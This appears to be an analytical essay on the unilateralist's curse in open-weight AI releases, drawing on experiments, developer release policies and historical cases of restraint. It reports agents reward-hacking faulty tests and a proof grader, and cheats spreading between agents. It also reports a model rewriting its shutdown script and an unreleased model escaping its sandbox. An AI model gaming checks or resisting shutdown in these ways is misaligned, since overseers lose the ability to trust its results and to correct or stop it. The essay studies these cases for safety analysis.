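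The last column of the table assumes that everyone in the group uses the threshold shown.

| Group | Threshold | Chance of opening B when the prize is in A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, one-cent prize | 76% | 17% |
| 3 people, $1 prize | 80% | 11% |
| 3 people, best threshold | 74% | 19% |
| 50 people, one-cent prize | 77% | 93% |
| 50 people, $1 prize | 81% | 83% |
| 50 people, best threshold | 97% | 6% |

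In groups of three, people came close to the best threshold with a one-cent prize and were slightly too cautious with a $1 prize. This looks like luck, since they used nearly the same threshold in groups of 50, where it was much too low. With that threshold and a one-cent prize, a group of 50 finds the prize only 53% of the time, while one person chosen in advance to follow their own hint would find it 75% of the time.

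The average threshold also hides the players with low thresholds, who cause most of the wrong openings. In Baldava's simulation, thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so some players act on quite weak hints. Including this variation raises the chance that a group of 50 wrongly opens B from 93% to 97%.

### When one vote decides

People can reason about what other people's choices mean, at least in small groups with a clear voting rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) tested the jury problem described earlier, in which jurors with doubts may still vote to convict. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) reports that people in that experiment voted strategically more often when the verdict had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. When they could hold a straw poll first, the difference shrank a great deal and the results looked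 more like those under majority rule. Goeree and Yariv (2011) found an even stronger effect when people could communicate more freely.

The coin-jar auctions described earlier are less encouraging, because the winners overpaid. The jury experiments also made it unusually obvious that other people's votes mattered. Someone alone with a downloaded model isn't voting, so they don't get that reminder that others have faced the same choice.

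Kim and colleagues also tested a rule under which one vote commits a team to fight. Teams of five played a bluffing game modelled on an international crisis, in which the side that moves first knows whether it is strong or weak and the other side doesn't. Some teams used the one-vote rule, and others fought only if at least three members voted to.

If each member had an independent 20% chance of voting to fight, the team would fight 6% of the time under majority rule and 67% under the one-vote rule. Members could cancel out this difference by voting to fight less often when one vote was enough. The two rules still led to significantly different outcomes, so members did not fully cancel it out.

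Standard game theory predicted these choices poorly. For weak first movers and for second movers, it did worse than assuming each side tossed a coin. A model that allowed for private differences between team members did much better. Real holders of AI models may therefore not reach the equilibrium that perfectly careful ones would, even if they share a goal and understand the rules.

People can also neglect how many others they harm. In the experiments in *One, two, many* (2016), one person decided whether to provide something that benefited either themselves or another person, at a cost to a group of payers. Many provided it even when the group was so large that the total cost far exceeded the benefit, whether or not they gained anything themselves. A substantial share cared about everyone's payoff but gave a large group no more weight than a small one. A holder who makes the same mistake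 could underestimate the harm of a step even with accurate information about how it would affect each person.

### From fifty players to thousands of holders

Higher stakes may make people more careful, but the games can't show by how much. Increasing the prize a hundredfold, from one cent to $1, raised the threshold by 4.4 points. If every further hundredfold increase had the same effect, a $1 million prize would raise the threshold in groups of 50 to about 95%, still below the best threshold. There is no particular reason to expect that rate to continue, and a catastrophe differs from a lost prize in ways that might make people much more cautious. Scenario studies can describe enormous stakes, but their participants lose nothing if they choose badly.

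Players also know things that model holders do not, such as how many others can act and how reliable their own evidence is. In a game with the same rules and 5,000 players, the best threshold for acting would be about 99.9%. Few people could tell whether their own judgement about a dangerous method was that reliable.

A more basic problem is that experiments of this size can measure average behaviour well but easily miss rare behaviour. Even if none of 1,518 participants made some especially reckless choice, the true rate could be as high as about one in 500, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean about ten such people among 5,000 holders. In the model with yes-or-no evidence, ten naive holders are enough to make everyone else's caution ineffective. A sample of ordinary people or professionals also may not resemble the people who would choose to download a research-capable model and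 look for new uses for it.

### AI agents that copy a cheat

A holder may leave some decisions to AI agents, and there is good evidence that agents' restraint depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

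Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that weren't given it.

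Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them afterwards cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record had labelled that cheat as accepted.

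Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

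These agents were breaking an explicit rule to pass a test. They were not judging what would be best for everyone, so they were not facing the unilateralist's curse. But the experiments show how badly the assumption that agents decide independently can fail when they see each other's work.

If one agent can do all the damage, other agents copying it adds little danger, just as shared mistakes add little. The 7% rate of cheating among agents acting alone may then matter more than the 94% rate among agents that had seen a teammate cheat. If 50 agents each had an independent 7% chance of taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one took it would be 97%.

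Copying could still lead to a serious step if agents first pick up the habit on minor ones. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of the agents whose first record had been empty, 32% cheated on the new problem. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Nobody knows whether the habit would extend from programming tests to something like publishing a dangerous method.

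#### Differences between models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. All the OpenAI models and both small open-weight models that Vaid tested were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat.

This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Even a reliably careful model protects the group only if everyone uses it and nobody retrains it.

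#### Agents that object

Some AI agents try to stop others from cheating. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents worked as a group on mathematical proofs. After solving 37 problems honestly, the group got the remaining 34 past the automatic grader in 27 minutes by sharing a way to fool it. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not enforce the rules.

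The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which methods of cheating spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. It found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged agents that were already misbehaving more than it led honest ones to cheat.

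### A game that any player can end

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested language models in a game where one player can impose a result on everyone. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and a single attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, and worst by doing nothing while someone else attacks. All players prefer lasting peace to a war in which everyone attacks.

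Four models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, played 80 games under each set of rules. With two players, 65% of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round, and the share rose to 81.3% with three players.

Adding a player increases the chance of an attack even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If the players' choices were independent, adding a third player would raise that chance from 65% to 79%. But in about half of the two-player wars both players attacked at once, so their choices were probably not independent, and a third player should have raised the chance by less. The players may therefore also have become more aggressive, which would fit their written reasoning, since it focused more on striking first and the danger of being attacked. But with only 80 games for each version, chance could explain much of the difference.

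When the two players in this game could send each other non-binding public messages, the share of games ending in an attack fell from 65% to 42.5%. In most of the games that still ended in an attack, one player attacked while the other held back. This is one of the few direct tests of whether communication restrains AI agents when any one of them can act alone. However, the game is closer to Tan's race between AI developers than to the unilateralist's curse, because players gain by attacking first and are not judging a shared question that they could get wrong. The experiment also used models that their developers have since replaced.

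## Why can one developer's release decide for everyone?

Thousands of holders can face choices like those in the experiments only after a developer publishes a model's weights. Publishing is itself an initiative that only a small group can take. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Amazon, Nvidia and a few other American companies bring the total to perhaps a dozen.

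The group of developers that publish their models can grow even if nobody learns to build better ones, because a company with closed models can start publishing them. The Chinese search company Baidu did this with some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's open-weight developers.

### What a release makes permanent

A company can add a filter to a closed model, retrain it or withdraw it, but none of this affects weights already saved on somebody else's disk. Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary external drive. Someone who can't afford the eighteen chips needed to load them today can keep the file until hardware gets cheaper.

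DeepSeek unintentionally showed that a release can be hard to undo. On December 3, 2026, it posted a twelve-page summary of its policy on when to publish weights. The document was gone from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), but the Chinese news site could still describe the contents in detail because users had saved copies.

A step that one holder can take alone requires only one surviving copy of a model. Someone could still take it after most people have moved on to newer models and hosting services have stopped offering the old one because few customers want it. Declining use helps if the harm depends on how many people use the model.

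Withholding a model is reversible, since the developer can still publish it later. Suppose a release would be worth 1 if the model turned out to be safe and −5 if it didn't, and the developer thinks it is 90% likely to be safe. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.4. If three more months of testing would show whether the model is safe but reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting has an expected value of 0.81, because the developer would then publish only a safe model. So it can be right to delay even a release that looks worthwhile. But if a rival publishes a similar model during those three months, the delay doesn't prevent the harm.

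### Abilities that appear after release

Before publishing a model, a developer can test only the abilities that methods available at the time can bring out. Drawing out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show is called elicitation, and its methods improve over time. People can train the model further, connect it to tools, or let it work longer on each problem.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now long out of date, was a standard example in 2025. Meta published it in July 2024, after tests in which it gave people no significant help with cyberattacks or with planning chemical and biological attacks. It answered most questions without first reasoning through them at length. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and an account of how to train a model to reason step by step.

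Within weeks, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere showed that a simple version of this training could take very little computing power. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips and roughly doubled its score on a mathematics competition for strong school students. The solutions came from a Google model, so Qwen may have gained some of the skill from them, though 1,000 examples is very little training data. That August, the American company Nous Research released a version of Llama 3.1 405B that could reason in this way, and Meta could not have prevented it.

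This showed that Meta's tests in 2024 could not cover everything people would later do with Llama's weights, though it did not show that Llama had become dangerous. OpenAI tried to account for some of these later uses before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. That kind of test covers what a determined attacker could do with the methods of 2025, but not with methods invented later.

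Old weights often matter less than one might expect because, as long as developers keep publishing, new models overtake old ones before anyone has exhausted what the old ones can do. For example, few people needed Llama by the time reasoning training became cheap, because DeepSeek had already published a stronger model to train.

Eliciting more capability from models after their release would matter most if developers stopped publishing new ones. People who already had the weights could keep improving the last models released, and models capable of research could do part of that work. Ending releases would therefore slow the progress of open-weight models but not stop it.

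### Does it help if the others hold back?

Suppose eleven of twelve developers refuse to publish a dangerous model, but the twelfth publishes one. People still get a dangerous model, and the eleven have lost users and influence without preventing anything. Restraint therefore seems pointless unless every developer joins in.

This argument assumes that someone will publish no matter what the others do. If each developer instead judges for itself, as in the basic formula, the number of developers willing to consider publishing matters a lot. The next table keeps that formula's assumptions about errors, but V* is now the true value of publishing one particular model, including everything holders later do with it.

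| Developers willing to publish | Chance of release at −1 | Chance of release at −2 | Chance of release at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 40% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 70% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 12 | 87% | 24% | 1.6% |

If five of the twelve developers stopped publishing, the chance of a mildly harmful release would fall only from 87% to 70%. For more harmful releases, the chance falls almost in proportion to the number of developers still willing to publish. The argument against restraint is therefore weakest where the harm is greatest. But if one developer publishes everything it makes, the chance is 100% in every row, and the others can affect only when the release comes and how good the model is.

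Even then, the delay may be useful. If Moonshot alone had held back Kimi K3.1 Pro, the delay would probably have been short, because its Chinese rivals are close. But by Raschka's measure, the model was 113 days closer to the closed frontier on release than Amazon's Ergo. If every Chinese developer had held back and American open models had stayed as far behind as Ergo, holders would have waited about 113 days longer for a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Like the closed labs' lead, that delay would help mainly against dangers that defenders can fix quickly.

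The real delay might be longer, because many American developers adapt Chinese weights. When a leading publisher withholds a model, the developers who follow it have one less competitor, but they also lose weights they could have built on.

A developer that keeps publishing its models while others hold back may not have the best model for the dangerous task. If its model is poor at finding software flaws, attackers gain little from it, even if it does well on general tests. But if a single developer publishes a model that is good at finding such flaws, it could give attackers the capability the others withheld.

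If some developers hold back their models, the incentives of the rest may also change. The last company publishing strong models would attract everyone who wants one, so it would have more reason to continue. But a company with no open rivals can keep its best model closed without losing those users to a competitor. Baidu moved towards open weights in a market full of open rivals, which fits the idea that publishing by some companies encourages others. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

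### Small steps from a moving baseline

Developers often justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low. This is a good argument for a model that adds nothing to existing dangers. Withholding it would prevent no harm, because an attacker would use a similar existing model instead. It would also leave researchers with one fewer system to inspect, and organisations with one fewer model that they can run without sending data to an outside company.

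Small risks from separate releases can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer refuses to publish a model that would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. Twelve developers each publish one model over a year, and each model adds 0.4 points. By the end of the year, the chance has risen by 4.8 points. No developer has broken the rule, but all of them would have refused to publish a single model that added 4.8 points.

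Each release raises the baseline of what is already available, and no later release can lower it. The most permissive developer therefore raises it for everyone. If eleven developers are willing only to match what is available but a twelfth is willing to go further, the other eleven will soon be able to match that as well. One release that should never have happened then becomes the reason for treating similar releases as harmless.

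The twelve-model example may exaggerate the danger, because defences can improve between releases. If software companies have fixed the flaws that last year's models could find, that part of the risk has gone. To find out whether this has happened, somebody has to compare the total danger with a fixed limit, because comparing a new model with last year's models won't show it.

#### Equal ability, more holders

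A new model can add risk without being more capable than existing ones. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is slightly less capable than the best open-weight model but runs on one chip instead of eighteen. Far more people can now run a model nearly that capable, so it is more likely that one of them will take a harmful step.

Chinese developers publish many smaller models. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, according to a headline listed in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The name indicates 35 billion parameters, so the weights would fit on one good graphics card if stored at half a byte each. A model of this size is probably much less capable than the best open models, but the best small models often match large ones from an earlier year.

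#### The same comparison in security rules

Some rules for protecting unpublished weights use a similar baseline. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) requires measures such as encryption and protection against insiders, but drops the requirement for models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. This makes sense for each model, because nobody needs to steal a model when they can download a better one. It also means that another company's release can remove the duty to protect a model that was worth guarding until then.

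### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's December policy considers the marginal risk of a release but also sets limits that apply regardless of what competitors publish. DeepSeek had long described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach", and the policy reaffirms its commitment to open weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek assesses open-weight releases separately from its website and paid API, so approval to offer a model as a service does not automatically allow the company to publish its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

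The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control is the most relevant to models that can do AI research. It means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). The behaviours covered include self-improvement, self-replication, and building or improving AI models without human direction.

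In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that outsiders can use. It then puts the new model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures and committee approval |
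| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

#### Limits that stay put

The red lines are the strongest protection against the ratchet because a rival's release doesn't move them. DeepSeek takes them from a risk framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. 观察者网 reports that there are five kinds, each defined by where people use the model, who poses the threat and which ability makes the harm possible. At L3, the people who want to publish a model have to show that it stays safely below the line.

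程 also reports that DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. A developer would need the cumulative figure to notice that twelve small increases in risk had added up to a large one. It is unclear how high that figure would have to be to stop a release.

It also helps to rate each area separately, because a model with mediocre general scores can still be the best open-weight model at one dangerous task, and an overall ranking would not show this.

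DeepSeek also tests every model it might publish with its online service's filters turned off, because the filters don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews describes tests by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them. Testing only the filtered service would have understated the unfiltered model's rate by more than a factor of three.

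These tests still don't show what a holder could do by retraining the model, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss. DeepSeek asks both whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether it is inclined to use it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so. That distinction is useful for a closed model, but a holder of an open-weight model can train the tendency in, so the ability should count for more.

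#### A model that changes tier

A model's tier can change as other models improve. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of loss of control and the leading closed model scores 70. DeepSeek has a model that scores 72, which puts it in L3, and decides not to publish it. Six months later the leading closed model scores 85, and DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L2. Then a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75. DeepSeek's model is now in L1, where it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

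DeepSeek would therefore hold back only as long as its rivals did. By the end of the example, withholding the model may be pointless, so the rule makes sense for DeepSeek alone. But if a dozen developers adopted the same tiers and one ignored them, the exception would gradually free the others from the stricter conditions. DeepSeek could prevent this by also requiring a red-line analysis in L1 whenever the open-weight model it uses for comparison might itself be over the line.

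The L3 conditions may also rarely apply, because open-weight models usually trail closed ones by a few months. For AI research, the result depends on the test, since an open model could be close to L3 on a programming test but far below it on a scientific one.

#### Who decides?

A new ethics committee must approve the release of any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

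A committee should make fewer mistakes than one enthusiastic executive, for the same reason that averaging several estimates works better than taking the highest. But its members work for the same company and see the same test results, so they will probably share some errors, and they may also share an interest in publishing. 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

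According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. If DeepSeek held back a model, another developer considering a similar one might therefore not know why. That developer might assume that DeepSeek had found a danger or wanted to keep a valuable model to itself.

### What other developers say

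观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, to limit the risk from publishing the weights. Unlike a filter on a hosted service, these changes stay with the model after release, but someone with the weights and suitable training data may be able to restore the abilities. It is also hard to make a model worse at exploiting software flaws without making it worse at finding and fixing them.

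Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 mainly restricts commercial use. Moonshot has in effect set the boundary between DeepSeek's L1 and L2 in any risk area where its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model.

Meta became more cautious after Llama 3.1. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's safety framework of February 2025 ruled out releasing a model that would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophe. The framework reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, so if two models could do the same thing, neither would qualify.

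OpenAI used both kinds of reasoning for gpt-oss. It checked the deliberately retrained model against its own threshold and compared it with existing open-weight models, concluding that it might add slightly to what they could do in biology. The company's general safety framework of April 2025 also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and would announce it publicly. The clause covers closed models too, so another company's release could lead OpenAI to weaken the safeguards on those as well.

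## Do safety norms and voluntary restraint survive the move from a few labs to thousands of users?

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival has released something dangerous. By contrast, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone, and who want what is best for everyone, should lower their readiness to act to the point where the group no longer takes harmful steps too often. Anyone who could block a good step alone should likewise become less ready to block it.

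Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle. People can deliberate together, correct their own estimates, or defer to the group on whether to act.

### Three routes to conformity

In deliberation, holders share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. Five labs could do this in one room. Bostrom and colleagues warn that talking takes time, that people may not know who the others are, and that people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

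Holders can correct their own estimates by asking how good the step would look if they were the most optimistic person in the group. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann suggests that a little communication could help a lot. Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who all know each other's conclusions, can't disagree. In principle, holders could therefore share only their verdicts and keep the dangerous details to themselves. But real people start from different beliefs, and everyone's honest verdict has to become known to everyone else. Five labs might manage a rough version of this, but nobody could collect honest verdicts from 5,000 strangers.

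Deferring in action asks less of people's reasoning. A holder can stay convinced that a step is good and still leave it alone. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". They discuss four norms that would achieve it if everybody followed them:

- Obey existing laws and customs that stop people from acting alone.
- Hold a majority vote among those able to take the step, and accept the result.
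- Imagine such a vote, and act only if the majority would be in favour.
- Let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest.

### The norms at five and at 5,000

A norm is easier to maintain when people can identify each other, notice when someone breaks it, and respond. The table compares five labs with 5,000 holders of an open-weight model.

| Norm | Can they identify one another? | Can they detect a breach? | Can they respond? |
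|---|---|---|---|
| Obey laws and customs | 5: yes. 5,000: no, though the law may not need them to | 5: usually. 5,000: only if the holder acts openly | 5: yes, through regulators. 5,000: only where the law reaches |
| Hold a vote | 5: yes. 5,000: no | 5: yes. 5,000: they may see the step but not who took it | 5: yes, by shutting out the offender. 5,000: hardly |
| Imagine a vote | 5: yes. 5,000: no | 5: rarely, because an honest misjudgement looks the same. 5,000: no | 5: by arguing. 5,000: hardly |
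| Let one member decide | 5: yes. 5,000: no | 5: yes. 5,000: they may see the step but not who took it | 5: yes, by shutting out the offender. 5,000: hardly |

Even five labs can't undo an irreversible step. Their response can only deter the next one.

#### Laws and customs

One advantage of this norm is that people already accept many of the rules. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from biology. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. The agreement had no legal force, but scientists needed the journals to publish their work, so a few editors could influence thousands of authors. Editors don't have that influence over someone who holds an AI model and can post a dangerous method online.

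Where no international law applies, obeying national law only moves the unilateralist's curse from users to countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

#### Real votes

The closest example of a successful group decision in Bostrom and colleagues' paper is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss the safety concerns. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where they reached consensus on guidelines. This is encouraging because far more than five people were involved. But they worked in laboratories, among colleagues who would have noticed a forbidden experiment, and they had to wait less than a year.

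Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should get a vote. In their example, four of five countries agree to accept the result, while the fifth wants to vote but plans to go ahead regardless. They suggest that excluding the fifth might be fairer and might encourage others to accept such votes. Five countries can find out which of them won't cooperate, but 5,000 anonymous model holders can't, so they don't know whom to exclude. Someone who plans to ignore the result also loses little by being left out.

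#### Imagined votes

Holders can imagine a vote without contacting each other, but they may misjudge what the others think. Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and each holder guesses the group's median opinion with an independent error a quarter as large as the spread of individual estimates. The chance that at least one holder wrongly expects a majority in favour is about 10% with five holders and 15% with 5,000, both far lower than with naive holders. If the errors are twice as large, the chance rises to about 25% with five holders and over 99.9% with 5,000.

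Leading labs publish safety policies and their chief executives write long essays, so the labs can guess each other's views fairly well. Most people who download a model have never stated a view. A holder who knows nothing about the other holders' opinions may assume that most of them would agree, and then imagining a vote won't change the holder's decision.

#### One person decides

A group could try to avoid the unilateralist's curse by letting one member, such as the tallest, decide for everyone, although Bostrom and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a norm would catch on. Five chief executives could easily work out who is tallest. With 5,000 unknown holders of a model, even a very tall holder can't be sure that nobody taller has a copy. The group could choose someone at random instead, but it would first need a list of members.

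### Small groups have a mixed record

Voluntary restraint can fail even among a few groups. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked the handful of groups studying uranium fission to keep their results private, because they might lead to a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard knew who the others were and saw the breach as soon as it appeared in print, but he couldn't stop it.

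American physicists later stopped publishing such work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, concluded from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

Restraint can also end when circumstances change. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the reasons for secrecy and confided in colleagues.

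Their other nuclear example is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which a few governments kept secret until the late 1970s. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and decided to publish it, arguing that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. The US government could act against a single named magazine, and in 1979 it obtained a court order to stop publication. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, which left little to protect.

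### Two labs and a weakness in cryptography

The clearest recent case of restraint among a few AI developers is from December 5, 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both posted a joint statement announcing that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models in the preceding months when they found them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the remedy is to move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics.

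Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had made a different choice a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The most likely reason for the different treatment in December is that working systems depend on the cryptography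 involved in that case.

This resembles the first of Bostrom and colleagues' norms, which is to obey existing customs. Security researchers have long practiced coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it and gives them time before publishing. The two companies could follow that custom instead of inventing a rule or holding a vote.

Their situation also made restraint unusually easy. The government knew whom to talk to. Each company's own systems need secure cryptography, and publishing an attack would have lost each company the trust of customers and officials. A replacement already existed, so waiting would clearly give people time to switch to it.

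Even so, the announcement was messy. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

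The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because we can count only the companies that come forward. A lab or an intelligence agency that found the same weaknesses and quietly used them would leave no public trace. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their announcement also let everyone else infer that there is something to find, much as Flyorov did from the missing papers.

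### If thousands of people could find the weakness

Nobody has seen what happens when thousands of people hold models able to find weaknesses like these, so what follows is inference.

Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests the discovery did not depend on one lucky guess. Suppose 5,000 people held equally capable models and one in a hundred, or 50 people, found the weaknesses. If each independently had a 98% chance of reporting them privately, the chance that all 50 did so would be 36%, compared with 96% for two equally trustworthy companies.

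The finder who published wouldn't have to be malicious. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether publishing a flaw is the only way to make organisations fix it, and someone who thinks it is could see publishing an attack as a public service. An academic might want to publish before a rival. A trader could bet that cryptocurrency prices will fall and then post the method.

It would also be less clear whom to tell. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies with direct contacts in their government. A researcher in Berlin or Shenzhen might not trust the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Even if every finder followed local custom, the secret would still reach several rival governments, and each could decide what to do with it.

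Safeguards like the ones the two companies are adding would do little, since holders can train them away.

The secret also has to last long enough for organisations to move to the newer standards. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations will presumably need longer. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, which would give defenders until the middle of April, counting from the announcement. The real delay is probably longer, because the models that found the weaknesses were more advanced than any on sale, and open models trail further in science than in programming. The companies' restraint therefore gives everyone else a head start, but its value depends on how quickly they use the time.

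### Pauses and speed limits

Leading labs have also slowed their own work, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI has since released a model named GPT-6 Astra.

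The second pause came in September, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 post about its safeguards, described the earlier pauses, judging by EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Some November reports about the post made it sound as if OpenAI had paused again.

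Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model before any accident had occurred. On November 30, its chief executive announced that the company had postponed this stage from November to January to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to other projects, including alignment, as Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

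*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. As a first voluntary step, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Of all the measures here, this waiting period is the most directly relevant to models that can do AI research.

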